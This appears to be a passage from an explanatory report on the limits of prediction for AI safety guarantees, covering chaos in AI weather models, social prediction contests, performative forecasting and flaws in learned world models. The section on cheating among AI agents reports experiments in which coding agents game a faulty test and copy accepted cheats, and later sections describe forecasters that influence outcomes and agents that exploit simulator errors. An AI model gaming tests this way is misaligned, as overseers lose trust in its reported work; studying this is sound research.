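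Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They trained networks on a simplified model of the atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but did not show the butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

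Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while its version with one-hour steps, in which tiny errors grew much faster, gave them for only 2.0 days. A simpler explanation for some of that drop may be that the one-hour network has to run 24 times as often and can add a new error each time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the average effect of small-scale motion on large weather systems without simulating the motion itself, and so avoid its rapid error growth. They caution that a network is not necessarily wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based model. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The physics of AI weather models* that the networks may be solving physical equations of their own.

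A network can therefore forecast well and still be a poor basis for a guarantee. A verifier might run an AI weather model from many starting states that fit the measurements and treat the range of results as a bound. With today's measurement errors, that range would be fairly realistic. But Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect becomes dominant once those errors fall to 10 or 20 percent of their present size. The network's range would then probably be too narrow and leave out weather that can happen.

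AI weather models don't reproduce the butterfly effect, but this matters little for everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are still large, and leading weather centres now use these models. Everyday forecasts can also keep improving within a two-week limit. According to Zhang and colleagues, forecasts of hurricane tracks gained almost a day of lead time per decade, and by 2016 a five-day forecast for the Atlantic was on average more accurate than a two-day forecast had been in 1990. This extra warning is valuable to a city deciding whether to evacuate.

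### What chaos leaves predictable

Chaos makes details unpredictable, but many totals and averages can still be predicted. In the frictionless pinball game, nobody can predict which disc the ball will hit on its 30th bounce, but its speed will be the same as at the start because the collisions conserve energy.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth generalises this point in *Chaos Induces Abstractions* (2021). When many balls collide in a box, tiny unmeasured disturbances soon make each ball's position unpredictable. Conserved quantities such as the total energy remain useful for predicting the distant future, and a long-range forecaster loses almost nothing by ignoring everything else. This helps explain why an engineer can predict the pressure in a sealed gas cylinder a year ahead from its volume, temperature and amount of gas, without knowing where any molecule will be.

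Climate, the statistics of weather over many years, is predictable for a different reason. No one can forecast the temperature in Berlin on a particular day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder than July, because the Earth's orbit determines how much sunlight the city receives. Averaging also helps over shorter periods. Vonich and Hakim cite work in which averages of many forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days.

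However, statistics are not always predictable. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose statistics drift unpredictably, and others that can settle into one of several patterns depending on how they start. Rare events are also hard to estimate, since forty years of weather data may not include a single once-in-a-century storm.

For the grid, this affects how far ahead different safety specifications can reach.

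| Specification | What it depends on | Effect of chaos on the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A battery fire never releases more heat than the building can absorb | The total energy in the battery | None |
| Wind farms supply at least a fifth of the region's electricity each year | Average wind over a year | Little, while the climate and the wind farms stay the same |
| Supply falls short for at most three hours a year on average | How often cold, windless spells occur | Little, but rare spells are hard to estimate |
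| Tomorrow's reserve covers tomorrow's drop in wind | The weather on one day | Reliable for days at most |
| No storm brings down a line onto an occupied house | The path and strength of individual gusts | Often only hours |

A grid operator can sometimes do without a forecast, for instance by keeping enough reserve capacity to replace every wind farm at once, but then some power stations stand idle most of the year.

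The AI system's own actions can also change an average. For instance, a dispatcher might set prices that lead factories to move their work to the evening. Specifications based on conserved quantities are safer in this respect, because no dispatcher, however capable, can get more energy out of a battery than it contains.

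## Contests and experiments on predicting people and groups

A world model that includes people has to use data about behaviour to estimate how many will lose a job, have a child or turn on a heater at six o'clock, because no conservation law limits these numbers. Social scientists have run large contests to test how much such data can predict. Groups are often easier to predict than individuals, but experiments show that even groups can be hard to predict when people copy each other.

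### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The data came from psychological tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and children. For half the families, contestants also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship, and whether the family faced eviction, the main carer lost a job, or the carer took part in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

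The organisers scored the 160 teams by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only 11 percent smaller than the error from always guessing the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89.

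A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or a close proxy, measured at age nine. The teams used widely varying methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best predictions were to the truth, so combining them hardly helped.

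All the teams did badly on the same unusual cases, such as children with very high or low grades and families that faced eviction. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6 percent of the families in the training data had faced eviction. A model that predicts "no eviction" for everyone would be right for 94 percent of those families and miss every eviction. Safety specifications are usually about rare bad outcomes, so for a safety guarantee this weakness is more serious than the low average score.

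### Missing information and learning error

Sara McLanahan, one of the contest's organisers, said that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They chose many of these families because the best model had badly mispredicted the child's grades.

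They split the expected error into two parts. If X is everything the data record about a child, Y the child's grades and f(X) the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first term measures how much grades vary among children whose recorded data are identical. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no method can remove it without other data. The second term, learning error, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true average for such children.

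The interviews turned up several sources of irreducible error. A girl given the pseudonym Bella did well until her father died, which happened after the data collection at age nine. Charles attended an online school and spent one term in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, which the surveys did not cover. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the answer did not distinguish her from children whose mothers were mildly distant.

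Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More variables about each family would reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more to learn from the same number of cases. A linear model with just 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 coefficients, and the contest had grades for only 2,121 children to estimate them from.

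*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to the word "irreducible" because a life that is hard to predict from one set of variables may be easy to predict from another. This dispute is largely about wording, since Lundberg and colleagues also define the term relative to the data. But no data collected by age nine could have included Charles's term in the basement. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, such as a day, and for outcomes that closely follow their own past values. Electricity demand five minutes ahead meets both conditions, but most of what could happen to a person harmed by an AI system meets neither.

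### Four million people in the training data

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether much larger datasets would improve predictions. In its contest, PreFer, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. One version used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 987 people in the training data. The other used government registers covering the income, work, housing and family ties of about four million people, mostly since the mid-1990s.

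The contest's measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of actual parents whom a model identifies and the share of its predicted parents who have a child. A perfect model scores 1.

| Method | F1 with survey data | F1 with registers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| People's stated intentions to have a child | 0.64 | Not recorded |
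| Best model in the contest | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best register model identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, but 45 percent of those it predicted would have one did not. The two columns are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model, which used people's answers about whether they wanted a child, scored 0.63. This was still no worse than the register model, which used 25 years of official records.

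One of the two more elaborate register models was a version of life2vec, a neural network that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. The other was a language model trained on life histories written as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method that combines many decision trees. The contest ran in 2024, so current AI models might do better. However, the best register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people, so a shortage of cases was not its main problem.

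To estimate the ceiling on predictive accuracy, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose intentions, age and partnership status were fully known. How quickly they conceived, whether the pregnancy succeeded and whether contraception failed were left to chance. The best models scored well below the ceiling, so better information could still improve predictions. But the simulation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, so the true ceiling may be lower.

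A different kind of data can greatly improve predictions. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. This success is relative to those other predictors, and the traits are fairly stable, which probably makes them easier to predict than an eviction or a birth in a particular three-year period.

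### Simulated people

Language models can also imitate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), built an AI agent for each of 1,052 Americans from a two-hour interview. They gave the agents and the people the same standard social survey and compared their answers.

The agents' accuracy was 85 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out. If someone gives the same answer 80 percent of the time, an agent with 85 percent relative accuracy matches 68 percent of their answers. Agents that knew only a person's demographic details reached about 70 percent on the same relative scale, so the interview added roughly 15 points. The agents did about as well at predicting personality scores and choices in economic games.

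These predictions are about individuals, but only about their answers to questionnaires and short tasks, not what they will do over the next year. Newer projects build such "digital twins" from questionnaires instead of interviews. Twin-2K-500, a dataset cited in *Mind the Gaps* (2026), covers over 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions.

A set of twins can match the average answer of a group while predicting its individual members poorly. Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question, and so do 60 percent of their twins. If the twins' answers were unrelated to those of the people they represent, only 52 percent of the pairs would match (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Such twins would be good enough to estimate how many customers will accept a new tariff, but not to prove that the tariff will leave no household without heating.

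### Eight worlds with the same songs

A grid operator often needs to predict only averages. If each of a million people has an independent 15 percent chance of having a child, the number who do will almost certainly be within 1 percent of 150,000, even if nobody can tell who they will be. This calculation fails if people's choices depend on each other.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), measured how much difference it makes when people can see what others chose. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the experimenters randomly assigned them to one of eight separate "worlds". Every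 world started with no downloads, and its members saw only their own world's counts.

Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in the eight worlds than among people who chose independently. The successful songs also differed from one world to another. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the songs they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the site listed songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more noticeable. Success then became more unequal and less predictable.

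More data about the listeners would not have helped predict these differences. Random assignment gave all eight worlds nearly the same mix of tastes, and the songs were identical, so a forecast based on the songs and the audience would be the same for every world. That forecast could not be right about all of them, because their results differed.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After thousands of listeners, each song's share settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Knowing every listener's rule exactly therefore doesn't help us predict which song will win.

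In principle, someone who knew the order in which people arrived and how each would react to every possible download count could calculate the result. But one early mistake would change the predicted counts for everyone who arrived later, and the error would grow much as a small measurement error does in a chaotic system. Forecasting from the first few hundred downloads is easier, but a verifier has to approve a plan before it is carried out.

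### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents that work in teams can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

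When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. At that rate, a team of 16 independent agents would produce about one cheat per round. But in Vaid's teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

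In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33 percent of the team agents already cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and measured how many agents cheated.

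| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. With gpt-5.6-luna, rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

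Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

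A test of a single agent mispredicts how a team will behave because each agent's work becomes part of what the next agents see, and the team soon creates conditions that the test did not cover. This distribution shift happens even though the model's weights never change. The 7 percent measured for a lone agent does not show what it will do after seeing that a cheat was accepted.

Evaluators can correct part of this error more easily than the organisers of Music Lab could. They can run the same model thousands of times, show it cheats that were accepted and cheats that were rejected, and measure how it responds. They would still need to know how often a first cheat appears and who sees it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may be very different in other kinds of work.

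### Forecasts that change the outcome

In Music Lab, people responded to what others had done. People can also respond to a forecast of what others will do, which makes the forecast a reflexive prediction. In the 1940s and 1950s, social scientists debated whether a published forecast of such behaviour could be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls the same year, argued that it could.

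Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome that follows. A correct forecast is a fixed point, a value with R(P) = P. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) recounts that both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a fixed point exists if R is continuous and bounded. For a single quantity between 0 and 100, R(0) is at least 0 and R(100) is at most 100, so a graph of R starts on or above the line R(P) = P and ends on or below it. Because the graph is continuous, it must meet the line somewhere.

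Suppose a grid operator publishes a forecast of the evening's demand in megawatts, and customers use less electricity when the forecast is high because they expect high prices:

R(P) = 1,000 − 0.25 (P − 800).

A forecast of 1,000 would be wrong, because demand would then be 950. The correct forecast is 960, because setting R(P) equal to P gives 1.25P = 1,200.

To calculate this, the operator has to know R, including how many customers will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera notes that forecasters may never learn this. According to Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

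An operator who does not know R can keep retraining, for instance by using each evening's demand as the next evening's forecast. The forecasts would be 1,000, 950, 962.5 and about 959.4, each with a quarter of the previous error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves that retraining converges in this way if the measure of error is well-behaved and people's response to the model is weak enough. In this example, "weak enough" means customers change their demand by less than one megawatt for each megawatt change in the forecast.

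If they change it by 1.5 megawatts instead, a correct forecast still exists, at 880, but retraining moves away from it: 1,000, 700, 1,150, 475. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges in a broader class of problems when it also uses older data. If the operator forecasts the average demand of all previous evenings, the sequence becomes 1,000, 700, 925, 887.5 and about 883.

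Retraining does not help if there is no fixed point. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. On a power grid, this could happen if millions of heaters switched off automatically whenever the published chance of a shortage reached 50 percent. A forecast of 100 percent would prevent the shortage, so the retrained model would forecast 0 percent. The heaters would then stay on and cause a shortage, and the forecasts would alternate between 100 and 0 percent forever. Keeping the forecast private would avoid the problem, as it would with the lamp wired to contradict a computer's prediction.

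Other forecasts come true because people act on them. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to Music Lab, reversed the songs' displayed popularity for 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Bank runs work similarly, since customers who expect others to withdraw their money have a reason to withdraw their own.

A system that learns to minimise its forecasting error may therefore learn to influence people. Suppose a bank charges borrowers more interest if it predicts a higher risk of default, and this raises their actual risk. With numbers that fit an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the risk for one group is

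0.7 + 0.2 (forecast − 0.5).

The correct forecast is 75 percent, and ordinary retraining would converge to it. But a forecast of 83 percent has a lower average squared error, even though it raises the actual risk to only about 77 percent and so overstates it. The higher forecast pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the outcome more certain and easier to predict.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however people respond, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy here means outcome indistinguishability, which roughly requires that a chosen set of tests cannot distinguish predicted outcomes from real ones. Forecasts can pass these tests and still harm the people they are about, so a verifier would have to treat publishing a forecast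 as an action and check its effects against the safety specification.

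## Tests of world models learned by AI

Systems that predict births or the weather learn their rules from past records. Engineers train world models for robots, games and driverless cars in the same way, mostly on video. They usually judge these models by their accuracy on data kept out of training. Since 2024, several experiments have found models that scored nearly perfectly but seemed to have learned the wrong rules. Work from 2026 has changed the explanation of some of these failures and found others, especially in long runs.

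### Predicting the next frame

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains the design behind Genie, Google DeepMind's series of video world models. An encoder network compresses each video frame into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A second network, F, predicts the next state from the current state and the action a:

zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ).

A decoder turns the predicted state back into a picture. Training adjusts F until its predictions match what came next in real videos.

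To look more than one step ahead, F has to start from its own last prediction, a procedure known as a rollout. Each step then adds a new error and passes on the old ones. If every step adds an error e and multiplies the existing error by k, the error after n steps is

e (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1).

Suppose a neural network predicts a system step by step, using each prediction as the input for the next. If each step multiplies the existing error by k and adds a new error e, the total never exceeds 10e when k is 0.9, but reaches about 1,160e after 50 steps when k is 1.1. Chaos in the real system can push k above one. So can the network itself, because its slightly wrong predictions may be unlike anything in its training data.

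Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained a network on simulated planets, gave it 50 positions from an orbit and had it generate the next 50. Small early errors grew so fast that the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. A single planet's orbit around a sun isn't chaotic, so the fault was in the network. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from small errors and made its generated orbits much more accurate, though too much noise made them less accurate again.

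### A street map learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan intersections. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both predicted a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time.

A high share of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it looks. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time because columns are rarely full.

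Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether each network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination was also the same. A correct map would score 1. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. They also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones. When they replaced 1 percent of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 percent. The random-walk network had trained on far more varied routes, and 74 percent of its routes were valid even when three-quarters of its turns were replaced. But the map they drew from that network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

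Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal workings of the same random-walk network and found a good map. They could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also edited the network's record of the taxi's position to place the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, the network's next move then led to the destination in at least one trial, so the network uses the map.

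The network made illegal turns mainly because its internal signal for the taxi's position weakened late in long rides. The training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, whereas the test rides began 32 moves away. When the signal was weak, the network sometimes chose a turn that was legal at a different intersection. Strengthening the signal removed much of the probability the network gave to illegal turns.

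The claim that this network's map is incoherent no longer holds, but the network is still unreliable, because 8.5 percent of the long test rides included an illegal turn. A verifier that approved routes because the map was accurate would approve some that the network could not follow. Richens and colleagues hope to extract world models from capable agents for safety purposes, but Beckmann and colleagues already had a true map of Manhattan to compare theirs with.

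### Orbits without gravity

A second experiment used planetary orbits, which follow a well-known law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. The network's predictions on held-out orbits had an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and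 velocities directly.

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to design choices. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It also received a long stretch of the orbit as input. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and gave their network only the last two positions. They could then read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When they gave the network 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read off the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. With the longer input, the network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

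The ellipse-fitting network also made better long-range forecasts, because noise affected it less. Anyone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the one that represented the force less accurately. This is not a problem for predicting the orbit of an undisturbed planet, but it is for a spacecraft that fires its engine, because its old ellipse no longer applies while the law of gravity still does. The spacecraft case matters more because world models are supposed to predict the effects of actions.

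### Video generators and physical laws

Video generators seemed to copy examples rather than learn physical laws in a 2024 study. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested generators trained from scratch on up to 3 million simulated clips of moving balls. For a ball moving at constant speed, the average error in velocity was 0.012, close to the 0.010 from the measuring method itself. The error rose to 0.427 when the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, and neither larger models nor more data reliably reduced it.

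The errors often resembled the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a video generator could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. After training on red balls and blue squares, it could turn a red square into a ball. More varied data helped with new combinations of familiar objects. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67 to 10 percent.

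In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much better results from six recent video generators, including Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, after training each one further on 5,206 clips of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. Wan2.2's average error in horizontal position was under one pixel on unseen cases. When they halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway, which never happened in training, Wan2.2 followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

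A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, with a 60-degree swing taking 7.1 percent longer than a 10-degree swing. Five of the six generators reproduced this effect, even though it accounted for only 0.74 percent of the squared movement in the training clips.

They needed two seconds of earlier motion to do so. Given only a still picture of a lamp released at 60 degrees, HunyuanVideo-1.5 showed the lamp motionless at that angle. Only Wan2.2 reproduced the effect from a still picture, in three of four runs. Like the taxi network, most of the generators had learned a good rule but could not always infer the state to apply it to.

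Li and colleagues did not repeat the tests with out-of-range speeds, so their results do not show whether newer generators pass them. General video training wasn't enough either, since none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases before the extra training. On *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, video models still do worse when several laws apply in turn, because the position and speed produced by one become the starting point for the next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

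### Interactive worlds and driving simulators

Some video models now let a user move through the generated world. *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on tasks lasting one to three minutes and scored them out of 100. An AI judge gave the scores in the last two columns, and its ranking of the models closely matched that of three human annotators.

| Model | Camera turns as instructed | Place looks the same on return | Physical plausibility | Continuing change |
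| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamX-World | 90 | 69 | 46 | 36 |
| Genie 3 | Not measured | Not measured | 67 | 22 |
| Cosmos 3 | 24 | 79 | 36 | 11 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 96 | 39 | 8 | 1 |

"Continuing change" covers processes such as melting or flowing, which should continue throughout the run. DreamX-World scored highest, at 36, and eight of the 12 models scored below 20. Image quality and accurate response to controls are poor guides to how well a model handles these processes. Matrix-Game 3.0 turned the camera correctly almost every time, but objects in its worlds rarely behaved plausibly. Such a model may suit a game, but a safety case depends on modeling slow processes correctly, such as an electrical transformer heating up.

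Robotaxi companies already use learned simulators for safety work. Waymo (2026) describes a world model that can replay a recorded drive with different decisions, for instance to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Older simulators, which reconstruct a scene from recordings, break down visually when the new route strays too far from the original. Waymo's model fills in the missing views, which makes the simulation more useful, but there are no recordings of those views to check them against.

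*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, a 2026 Axios article, quotes a sceptic who asks where the ground truth is. Waymo answered by citing its cars' safety record, which is only indirect evidence about its simulator. The rival company Waabi reported a "realism score" of 99.7 percent, which compares how its software drives in matching simulated and real situations. Waabi argues that comparing overall statistics, such as how often cars brake hard, is not enough. Those statistics can match even if the simulator gets individual situations wrong, a problem that digital twins of people share.

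Paired tests are therefore better evidence, but engineers can run them only in situations they can reproduce on a real road, which excludes most serious crashes. *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a 2026 post from Stanford Law School, adds that one flaw in a simulator can spread to every system trained or certified in it. The post recommends validating a simulator for each intended use before anyone relies on it.

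### How planning selects the model's errors

A planner uses a world model to compare many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. This favours plans that the model overrates.

Suppose a planner uses a model to compare 1,000 plans that would all work equally well. The model scores each plan with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each plan has about a 1 in 1,450 chance of an error above 3.2σ, so there is roughly an even chance that at least one of the 1,000 errors is that large. Because the plans are equally good, the planner always picks the one with the largest error, which averages about 3.2σ. The average would be 1.5σ with 10 plans and 4.9σ with a million.

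On the grid, each plan might let the frequency fall to 49.75 hertz, below the limit of 49.8. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 hertz, it will predict a minimum of about 49.91 for the chosen plan, making the plan appear safe. Yet a test on randomly selected plans would correctly show that the model has no bias.

The overrating is smaller if some plans really are better or if the errors are similar across plans. It can be much larger if the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. If the errors are five times as large for 10 unfamiliar plans among the 1,000, the planner will pick one of those 10 about 95 percent of the time. Yet those 10 plans raise the model's typical (root-mean-square) error over all 1,000 by only 11 percent.

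*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a planner can almost always be misled in this way. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks some policy above one that is actually better. If a planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks them all in their true order or all the policies are equally good. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

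Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before large ones become possible. Let d be the largest error in the model's probability for any event in the next step, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator tolerates reversals worth up to one step's full reward, the safe horizon is

H = 1 + 1/√d.

H is an effective horizon because the calculation gives later rewards less weight. With d at 1 percent, H is 11 steps, or 55 minutes on the grid. Reaching 288 steps, a full day, would require a d of about 0.0012 percent. The formula gives the worst case over all tasks, so a particular task may allow a longer horizon. H grows with the square root of accuracy, faster than the horizon of a chaotic system, which grows only with the logarithm.

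### Agents that exploit their simulators

Agents also exploit errors in learned world models in practice. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulation of a scene from the video game *Doom*, where it had to dodge monsters' fireballs to survive. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In the least random version of the simulation it survived for about 2,100 time steps, but in the actual game it lasted only about 190, slightly fewer than an agent moving at random.

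Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator more random so that the trick no longer worked reliably. At the best setting, the agent survived for about 920 steps in the simulator and 1,090 in the game. With more randomness, the simulator became too difficult to learn from, and survival in the game fell to about 750 steps.

Another remedy is to keep rollouts short, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes as a common way to stop errors from accumulating. But the planner then cannot account for consequences that occur after the rollout ends. For example, a planner using one-hour rollouts might choose a dispatch plan that leaves a reservoir empty by evening.

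Engineers can also train an ensemble of models and average their scores. With five models whose errors are independent, the overrating in the example above falls from 3.2σ to 1.4σ, and training takes about five times as much computation. But models trained on the same recordings tend to share some errors, which averaging does not remove.

Pessimistic planners avoid situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. For example, the 2020 method MOReL treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends. This gives strong guarantees on the resulting policy's performance, but it rules out good plans that nobody has tried. It also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, and a network can make wrong predictions with high confidence about situations missing from its data.

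A fourth approach is to keep correcting the simulator. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. A robot-training method called World-VLA-Loop therefore feeds the behaviour of each updated policy back into the simulator. This suits tasks in which failures do little harm, but not those in which a failure could cause a blackout.

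### What a held-out score can show

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that passing a test shows only that a neural network handles that one case. Worden's example is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. After 120 correct answers, the next could still be wrong, because nobody has a theory of how the table works.

Testing a model on a random sample of the cases in which people will use it can put an upper limit on how often it fails, as with the rule of three, without any theory of how it works. A held-out score is therefore good evidence about the model's average accuracy as long as conditions don't change.

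A planner, however, chooses the plans its model rates highest, and the model can be wrong about these far more often than about plans in general. Suppose a model is right about 99.9 percent of plans, and its errors make dangerous plans look excellent. If a planner uses this model to compare 1,000 randomly generated plans, there is a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that they include at least one dangerous plan the model misjudges. The planner will choose such a plan whenever there is one, so most of the plans people carry out would be dangerous.

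Evaluators can do better by testing the model on plans the planner has chosen, but they have to repeat the test whenever the planner changes. They can also check each chosen plan with a second model. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model won't tend to overrate the chosen plans. This check fails if the planner can search for plans that both models rate highly, because it will then find plans that both overrate.

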